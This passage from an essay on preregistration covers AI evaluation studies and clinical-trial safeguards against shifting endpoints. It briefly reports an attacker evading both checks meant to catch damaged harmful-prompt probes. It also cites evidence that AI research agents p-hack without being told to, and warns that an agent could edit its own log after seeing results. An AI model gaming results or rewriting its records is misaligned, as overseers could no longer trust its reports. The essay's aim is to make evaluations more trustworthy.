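A plan can also specify what happens if something goes wrong. Xu and Chen's plan had only one penalty, so when a list of hashes was missing, all their claims lost their confirmatory status. They were right to apply the penalty, because registration is meant to prevent changes like softening a rule after seeing the results. A milder rule has to be in the plan from the start. Shire and Kim's plan had one for hardware. If a model's activations differed by more than a set amount between two types of GPU, they would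 extract the affected activations again on one type and repeat the analyses. The difference exceeded the limit, so they did this, and no verdict changed.

### Three amendment records

Zhang and Yang describe six "locks", one for each stage of their study of judge upgrades. Each lock contains hashes of the settings, prompts and analysis code, and they say they wrote it before the judges produced any output for that stage. They also log 17 amendments. In one, they raised the limit on output length after 18 of 202 replies from a judge were cut off, and in another they collected 114 missing scores so that an analysis could use the planned 40 proposals instead of 21.

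The log also shows how to treat a promising exploratory result. Lists of defects had seemed to narrow the gap between judge versions. Before producing any scores for the Mistral replication, Zhang and Yang wrote an amendment that fixed its direction, scale and statistical test. The replication failed, and they report it beside the original result.

Not all 17 entries are amendments in the sense used here. Ten came after the last of the six stages, and four of those are exploratory analyses of existing scores. Zhang and Yang label these four as exploratory, but they also say in general that they documented each amendment before unblinding the affected result, which is hard to apply to analyses designed after the paper had been drafted. Readers can recompute the results from 14,882 released judge calls and compare the files with the hashes. However, the paper lists only five lock files, with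 none for stage 1b, and because Zhang and Yang wrote the locks themselves, the hashes cannot prove that each lock came before its data.

Sunkavalli amended the plan for the essay-marking study only once, after independent reviewers criticised its design. At that point Sunkavalli had seen summary figures from a 30-essay pilot but had computed nothing from the main data. The amendment demoted one hypothesis to descriptive and another to exploratory, and added a stricter test of whether judges' severity changes their ranking, which found no effect.

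The plan still contained ambiguities. Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would be as accurate as a second trained marker, but did not say how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold for. The best judge was that accurate on one set. Sunkavalli discloses both readings and counts the prediction as unsupported, which is the right way to resolve an ambiguity found after the result is known.

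The halo effect, the tendency of a marker's general impression to influence every sub-score, was a harder case. In the registered comparison, the judges appeared to show slightly more of it than people did, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the same English essays, and none showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. The later comparison is exploratory, but it deserves more weight because it is better designed. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the original prediction might not have prompted the extra check, and leaves the question open.

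An appendix lists the deviations that affected an analysis or a claim. Readers can also check the plan against a hash and see that all 110,571 recorded calls are dated after the plan. But Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to the Open Science Framework only on 28 August 2026, after collecting the data, and states that no outsider can confirm the plan's earlier date.

Shire and Kim's registry is the longest, with 137 entries, of which 107 state a prediction. The paper reports all of them, including the failures. Of the 23 entries about ways to repair a probe, 12 predictions held, eight did not and three had no verdict. One refuted hypothesis was that no single attacker could evade both of their checks for damaged probes. An attacker who controlled the update evaded both for one of three categories of harmful prompt.

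The number of successful predictions is not very informative by itself. Shire and Kim point out that some were bound to hold given the definitions used, and others only checked that a step of the experiment had worked. They also used Claude to draft the predictions, and a language model makes it easy to draft many. They registered no primary prediction for their most striking result, that the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine first-phase cases, and they label the result descriptive.

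"Registered" here means that the authors saved a dated entry in their own repository. For two entries, the prediction and its result first appear in the same saved version, so nobody can tell which came first. Shire and Kim disclose this, and neither entry supports a claim in the main text. Readers can follow the order of the other entries in their public repository, though authors can rewrite a repository's history. All three records clearly show what the authors changed and which predictions failed, but none gives an outsider firm proof of when the authors settled the plan.

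### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a way to avoid both the missing proof and Hippocrates' early look at his soldiers. Researchers who use a language model to label data develop their prompts on current models, then register the whole procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the final analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They can't have adjusted the prompts to suit that model, because it wasn't available.

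To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues played a dishonest researcher on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, so the true share should be zero, and the researcher succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, a model chose the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs, and the researcher succeeded if the model chose it in at least 53%, which would suggest that a diet had worked.

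They tried 11 configurations. Six used different prompts: a plain one, one that asked for evidence in favour of the desired answer, one with detailed instructions, one with leading language, one with worked examples, and one that praised the method and gave rules for unclear cases. Two more used the plain prompt with different sampling settings, and the last three presented ten items at once.

Thomas and colleagues first ran these on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, configurations, parsing rules and thresholds on AsPredicted, a public registration site. Eligible models were new general-purpose chat models from the same four companies, excluding small and specialised versions. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March.

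Seven combinations of task and configuration had produced a false finding on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration. Six of the seven did not produce one on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was too new to be on the registered list of pilot models, but including it did not make the method look better. The previous release, GPT 5.3, had five false findings, and none of them would have carried over to Grok 4.20.

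The commitment was still necessary, because a researcher free to search other configurations on Grok 4.20 would have found five false findings among the 22 combinations. In exploratory follow-ups on five later models, none produced a false finding about the peer reviews. On the diaries, GPT 5.5 produced five false findings, Grok 4.3 two, Claude Opus 4.7 one and Claude Opus 4.8 none, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave too few valid answers to count.

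Across all 20 models, about three-quarters of the false findings disappeared on the next usable model:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all usable combinations with a false finding | 12% | 24% |

The last row is calculated from their full results. On the diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next (27% against 24%). The method is supposed to achieve this, but the small difference also suggests that many of the diary findings were luck. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in 31% of runs. Only two of the 44 findings reached 59%, the level that a standard one-sided test requires with 100 pairs. On the peer reviews, past success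 roughly doubled the chance of another false finding, so some of the bias was real and persisted when the model changed.

A strategic researcher could keep somewhat more false findings by registering the configuration with the strongest effect, or the one that had worked most often, but at least 60% still disappeared. With models from only one company, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small. The method also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the effect again about as often as the same model did on a new sample. A researcher registering on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

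The main drawback is that nobody can check the new model against human labels before committing to it. It might turn out to be a poor judge, as Mistral 3.2 was for research proposals. Thomas and colleagues recommend registering conditions that the model must meet, such as a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of invalid answers. The method suits a single claim better than a long series of measurements, which needs the same judge throughout.

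A researcher can also register many plans and reveal only one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a waiting period, but someone determined to cheat could still spread the plans across several sites.

Vaccaro argued in 2026 for preregistering experiments with AI agents. These experiments involve many choices, including the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts, and a team can often repeat an experiment with little effort until it likes the outcome. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that agents that conduct research themselves p-hack without being told to, and propose requiring them to commit to a procedure before the confirmatory model is available. A third party should keep the record of that commitment, since an agent with access to its own log could change the plan after seeing the results.

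## What do clinical trials do to keep an endpoint from moving?

A clinical trial judges a treatment by its endpoint, a defined outcome such as survival after one year. Drug companies fund many trials and have a lot at stake in the results, so regulators want the endpoint fixed before anyone can tell which definition would favour the drug. Their main safeguard is blinding, which keeps the people who settle the data and the analysis from knowing which patients received the drug until both are final. Blinding protects a trial better than a registered plan alone. Researchers still often publish a different endpoint from the one they registered and rarely mention the change.

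### From the protocol to the unblinding

Suppose a company, called the sponsor, tests a blood-pressure drug on 400 patients, half of whom get a placebo. The sponsor first writes a protocol with the trial's design, its endpoints and the main features of the analysis, and enters the trial in a public registry before the first patient joins. The US FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), agreed with regulators in Europe and Japan, recommends that sponsors usually choose one primary endpoint and define it exactly as the analysis will use it. "Mortality" would be too vague, because a trial could compare the share of patients alive on a given date or the whole distribution of survival times.

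Cut-offs also need to be fixed in advance, for the same reason as a probe's threshold. A sponsor might count patients as successes if their diastolic pressure, the lower of the two usual readings, falls below 90 mmHg. In the same trial, 100 of the 200 patients on the drug and 90 of the 200 on placebo could get below 90, which is no clear difference, while 124 and 100 get below 92, which is a statistically significant one. Anyone who could choose the cut-off after seeing these results could therefore decide whether the trial favoured the drug.

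The statistical analysis plan adds the technical detail, such as which test to run and how to handle missing readings. The sponsor can write it after the protocol and revise it during the trial.

After the last patient's last visit, statisticians carry out a blind review, in which they can see every reading but not who took the drug. They might find an impossible blood pressure reading of 900 mmHg, or 15 patients who missed the final visit, and decide how to handle them. Since they can't tell which decision would make the drug look better, they can't favour it, even unconsciously. The FDA allows decisions about exclusions, outliers and additional variables at this stage, but not by anyone who has worked on an unblinded interim analysis.

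The sponsor then locks the database. ICH, the international council of regulators and drug companies that also drew up E9, tells sponsors in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) to restrict editing of the data before they unblind the trial. The statisticians receive the treatment codes only after the lock, and then run the planned analysis.

| Step | What becomes fixed | Who may still change something |
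|---|---|---|
| Protocol and registration | Primary endpoint, main analysis | The sponsor, by an amendment that the trial statistician also approves |
| Trial under way | Method of data collection | Staff who haven't seen results by treatment, for example to enlarge the sample |
| Blind review | Statistical analysis plan | Blinded statisticians, with an amendment if a main feature changes |
| Database lock | The data | Nobody, as a rule |
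| Unblinding and analysis | The confirmatory result | The sponsor, in exceptional cases that it justifies and reports |

An exceptional case might be a discrepancy in the data that would make the result unreliable. The investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at a given hospital, has to authorise the correction, and the computer system keeps the old value. ICH also bars the sponsor from having exclusive control of the data, so that the sponsor can't change them without leaving a record. An AI team that uses append-only storage has a similar record of changes, but the team usually controls that storage.

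Changing the endpoint can be legitimate while the trial is still blinded. For example, another trial may have shown that the planned measure is a poor guide to patients' health, or too few patients may have died in the two groups combined for a comparison of deaths to be useful. The sponsor can then amend the protocol and give the reason. The FDA considers redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding "almost always" unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

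Some trials have a committee that sees each treatment group's results during the trial, so that it can stop the trial if patients are being harmed. Its members shouldn't help choose a new endpoint, since they know which one would favour the drug.

### Patients who stop taking the drug

A trial can measure its endpoint precisely and still not specify exactly which treatment effect it is meant to estimate. For example, the sponsor has to decide how to count patients who stop taking the drug because of side effects. ICH refers sponsors to an addendum on estimands, which are exact descriptions of the effect a trial is meant to estimate, including how such patients are counted.

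Suppose 100 patients get a drug and 100 get a placebo. In the drug group, 60 of the 80 patients who finish the course improve, as do 8 of the 20 who stop. In the placebo group, 62 of the 95 who finish improve, as do 2 of the 5 who stop.

| How the trial treats patients who stop | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count their outcome anyway | 68% | 64% | +4 points |
| Count stopping as failure | 60% | 62% | −2 points |
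| Leave them out | 75% | 65% | +10 points |

The first two rows answer different but reasonable questions. The third is hard to defend, because the patients who can tolerate the drug may differ from those who can tolerate the placebo. An evaluator faces the same choice when an AI agent crashes or runs out of time, as in the Inspect example where accuracy was either 1/2 or 1/3. The rule belongs in the plan because one model may crash more often than another.

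### Keeping human measurement steady

Many endpoints depend on judgements such as whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack, whether a tumour has grown, or how depressed someone seems. The people who make these judgements are part of the instrument. Their standards can drift, or they can favour one treatment. Trials use three methods to prevent this.

An adjudication committee reviews the events that hospitals report. For a suspected heart attack, the hospital sends the test results and notes, with anything that reveals the treatment removed, and specialists on the committee decide whether the case meets the protocol's definition. ICH recommends that the committee normally be blinded to treatment, even if the patients and their doctors know who is getting the drug. It also calls for written procedures and a record of the decisions.

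In central reading, one small group of trained readers assesses the scans from every hospital. This removes differences in how hospitals read scans, although the group's standards can still drift over time. ICH therefore recommends that sponsors monitor central reading too if it affects an important endpoint.

For interviews and rating scales, sponsors train raters on recorded interviews with agreed scores and let them start only if their scores come close to the agreed ones. Having raters score recordings again during the trial can reveal drift. Raters who know that a recording is a test may take more care than usual, so good agreement on recordings doesn't guarantee good agreement on patients.

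Blinding the assessors can greatly change the measured effect of a treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average, with a wide confidence interval from 4% to 57%.

Adding a committee seems to make less difference. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) compared committees' assessments with those of the local doctors in 47 trials and found almost identical treatment effects on average. An average can hide individual trials where the committee mattered, but a sponsor whose local assessors are already well blinded probably gains little accuracy from a second assessment.

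In a trial of mesalamine, a drug for ulcerative colitis, central reading changed whether the result was significant. Feagan and colleagues reported in 2013 that 30% of patients on the drug and 21% on placebo had gone into remission, which wasn't a significant difference. A central reader then examined videos of the patients' bowels and judged that 31% of the patients had not been ill enough to enter the trial. Without those patients, the remission rates were 29% and 14%, a significant difference. The local doctors' judgements had apparently hidden the drug's effect. A new trial could reasonably require central reading from the start, but choosing between the two results after seeing both would also move the endpoint.

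### Endpoints that change before publication

Regulators can inspect a trial and refuse to approve a drug. Journals have less power and, judging by one large test, have not always used it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the protocol from before the trial, or with the registry entry if no such protocol was public. The check followed CONSORT, a guideline on reporting trials that lets researchers change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so declared changes counted as correct.

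Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
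|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it published and offered no view of its own. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed the journal as a supporter. They said they lacked space for every secondary outcome, but their 22 trials included 63 new ones that were not declared as new. They suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that had taken Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

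*JAMA* said that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out missing secondary outcomes or discrepancies with a registry. Editors at *Annals* wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship" because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is true, but researchers who change an outcome should still declare the change. The editors' point that registry entries can be vague is stronger. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

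One exchange concerned a hepatitis C trial whose planned outcome was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. Editors at the *New England Journal* cited a "week 4" result as proof that the paper included this outcome, but that result came from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. The time of a measurement is part of an endpoint's definition, and it is apparently easy to get wrong. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology trials, a changed assessment time was the most common major discrepancy.

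The 87% is the share of trials that required a letter, and one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require one. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether a discrepancy affected a trial's conclusion, so the figure does not measure how many trials were misleading. The journals' trials had a much better record on primary outcomes, which usually matter most.

### Are recent trials better?

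A more recent sample gives a less alarming figure for primary outcomes, but the problem remains common. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Of these, 69 (53%) had registered before or within 30 days of starting, and 24 of those 69 (35%) had a substantive discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. The estimate is rough because the interval runs from 24% to 47% and a single researcher extracted the data.

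Comparing a paper with the latest registry entry can miss a changed endpoint, because researchers may have edited the entry to match the paper. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) therefore examined the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. For a random sample of 292 trials, it also compared the entries with the papers. Primary outcomes had changed at some point in 161 of these trials (55%), and in 41 trials (14%) the change was visible only in the registry's history. Only two of the 161 papers disclosed a change.

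Many of these changes were small, such as adding a detail about how staff took the measurement. Major changes, in which researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one, affected 23% of the sample. In 36 of the 1,746 trials, researchers made a major change to the registered outcome after the results had come out. The reviewers often disagreed at first about how to classify differences between registry and paper, partly because papers didn't clearly name a primary outcome.

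*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* also found that late registry edits were common. Of 51 trials with a substantive change, 61% recorded it after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome and another 37% after publication. Some researchers may have decided on the change earlier and updated the registry late. The date of the entry matters because a reader can't tell a late update from a choice made after seeing the results.

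The direction of the changes gives some evidence of bias. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of trials in prominent journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The paper also describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 if the treatment has no effect, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. Someone who wanted a strong effect could have chosen a definition that produced one, though there is no evidence that anyone switched definitions in that trial.

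### A trial whose conclusion changed

In Study 329, the company that is now GSK tested the antidepressant paroxetine against an older drug and a placebo in 275 adolescent patients. The protocol named two primary endpoints: the change in a standard depression score, and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score halved or fell to 8 or below.

Neither endpoint showed a significant benefit. About 67% of patients responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo. But the paper, published in 2001, also reported the share of patients whose score had fallen to 8 or below, without counting those whose score had only halved. By this definition the figures were 63% and 46%, a significant difference. The paper concluded that paroxetine was effective for depression in adolescents.

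Jureidini and colleagues later obtained company documents and counted at least 27 tested outcomes. None of the four that favoured paroxetine was among the eight in the original protocol. In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial according to the protocol and found no benefit over placebo, along with more serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

Both analyses used the same patients and depression scores. The problem with the 2001 paper was the choice of which percentages to emphasise. Readers could have checked every percentage without finding an error, and they needed the protocol to see the problem.

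### Locked diagnostic algorithms

A diagnostic algorithm that turns a patient's measurements into a category is very similar to a probe. It has weights and a threshold, and its developers can keep adjusting both until it does well on the available patients. The best-known failure of such an algorithm happened at Duke University, where Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues developed predictors that used gene activity in a tumour to choose a chemotherapy drug. They published the work in 2006, and Duke later used the predictors to assign treatment in three clinical trials.

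Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at another cancer centre, tried to reproduce the predictors from the published data. They found gene lists that had slipped by one row, so the researchers had named the wrong genes. They also found that some "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed, which could lead a predictor to recommend the drug least likely to work. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them in 2010 and ended them later that year. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in his research.

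The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the case in its 2012 report *Evolution of Translational Omics*. It recommended that developers define a test completely, including every computational step, and lock it before validating it, which they should do on samples that played no part in training. The test must also stay unchanged during a trial of its usefulness to patients, because otherwise the result would not apply to any single version.

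Locking the Duke predictors would have given independent statisticians a fixed version to check, and a fair validation would probably have exposed the reversed labels. Locking would not have corrected the labels, however, so the report also asked researchers to make their data and code available.

#### Planned changes after approval

A permanent lock would be a poor rule for software that hospitals use for years, because scanners and patients change. The traditional alternative, a new application to the regulator for every significant change, is slow. In December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices, which let a manufacturer get certain future changes approved in advance. Such a plan has three parts:

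1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control them.

For software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the new version still detects at least 92% of cases in a sealed test set and raises false alarms in no more than 10% of healthy patients. If a version detects only 91%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because that would be a different use and need a new application.

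The team with a probe could write a similar plan for model updates. The plan might specify which benign prompts to run through the new model, how to reset the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate, and how low the detection rate can fall before the team has to refit the probe. The team would then make these choices before seeing how the new model behaves.

However, the FDA asks whether the new version is safe and effective, while a researcher comparing results from March and June also needs the two versions to give comparable scores. If X-ray software went from detecting 92% of pneumonia cases to detecting 95%, a hospital would welcome the improvement, but a study of how common pneumonia is could mistake the additional detections for more illness. A change plan for an evaluation should therefore also require both versions to score the same stored outputs.

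CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline, requires researchers who test an AI system in a clinical trial to state which version of the algorithm they used. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials of AI systems and found that researchers had followed most of the guideline, but the algorithm's version was among the items they most often left out. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the trial tested.

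### What carries over to AI evaluation

Blind review would be the most useful practice to copy, and it takes little work. A colleague can replace the models' names with random codes before the analysts open the results. The analysts then decide how to handle unreadable answers, crashed runs and outliers, freeze those decisions, and only then learn which code belongs to which model. Analysts usually know the names throughout, so even a sincere decision about a broken parser may depend on which model's score it would raise.

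The codes won't always hide the models, because an analyst may recognise a model's style or guess that the highest scores belong to the newest release. Drug trials have a similar problem when side effects reveal who is taking the drug, and the FDA then asks for special care in the blind review. An evaluation team could hide the averages and show the analysts only the failed or ambiguous outputs, mixed together. Some clues would remain, but far fewer than in a spreadsheet that names the models.

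Adjudication is also useful in AI evaluation, especially for items on which a judge changes its verdict between runs. People who don't know the models' names could settle those items by a written rule. The evidence from trials suggests spending money first on blinding whoever gives the original scores, which is probably worth more than a second opinion on every item.

Locking the data protects a drug trial partly because the data are so hard to replace. A sponsor that dislikes its result can't quickly repeat the trial, but an AI team can lock one set of outputs and still generate another in an afternoon. Each new set adds another chance of a false finding, as does each extra instrument a researcher tries. An evaluation plan therefore has to fix the number of runs as well as the instrument, and the team has to keep and report every run.

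It is also an advantage that AI outputs are easy to generate. A sponsor that discovers after unblinding that it chose a bad endpoint may need years and a new group of patients to test a better one. An AI team can test a better endpoint on new outputs within days, so it has less excuse than a drug company for presenting an exploratory result as a confirmed one.

Enforcement is the hardest part for AI evaluation to copy. A drug sponsor that changes its endpoint risks losing approval, and inspectors can ask for its records. No regulator enforces a freeze on AI evaluation instruments, and a model's developer often chooses the instrument, runs it and publishes the score. The five journals in Goldacre and colleagues' study had public commitments and outside critics, yet two of them printed none of the 31 correction letters they received. A voluntary promise to freeze an AI evaluation is unlikely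 to work better unless somebody outside the team holds the frozen version and compares it with what the team reports.
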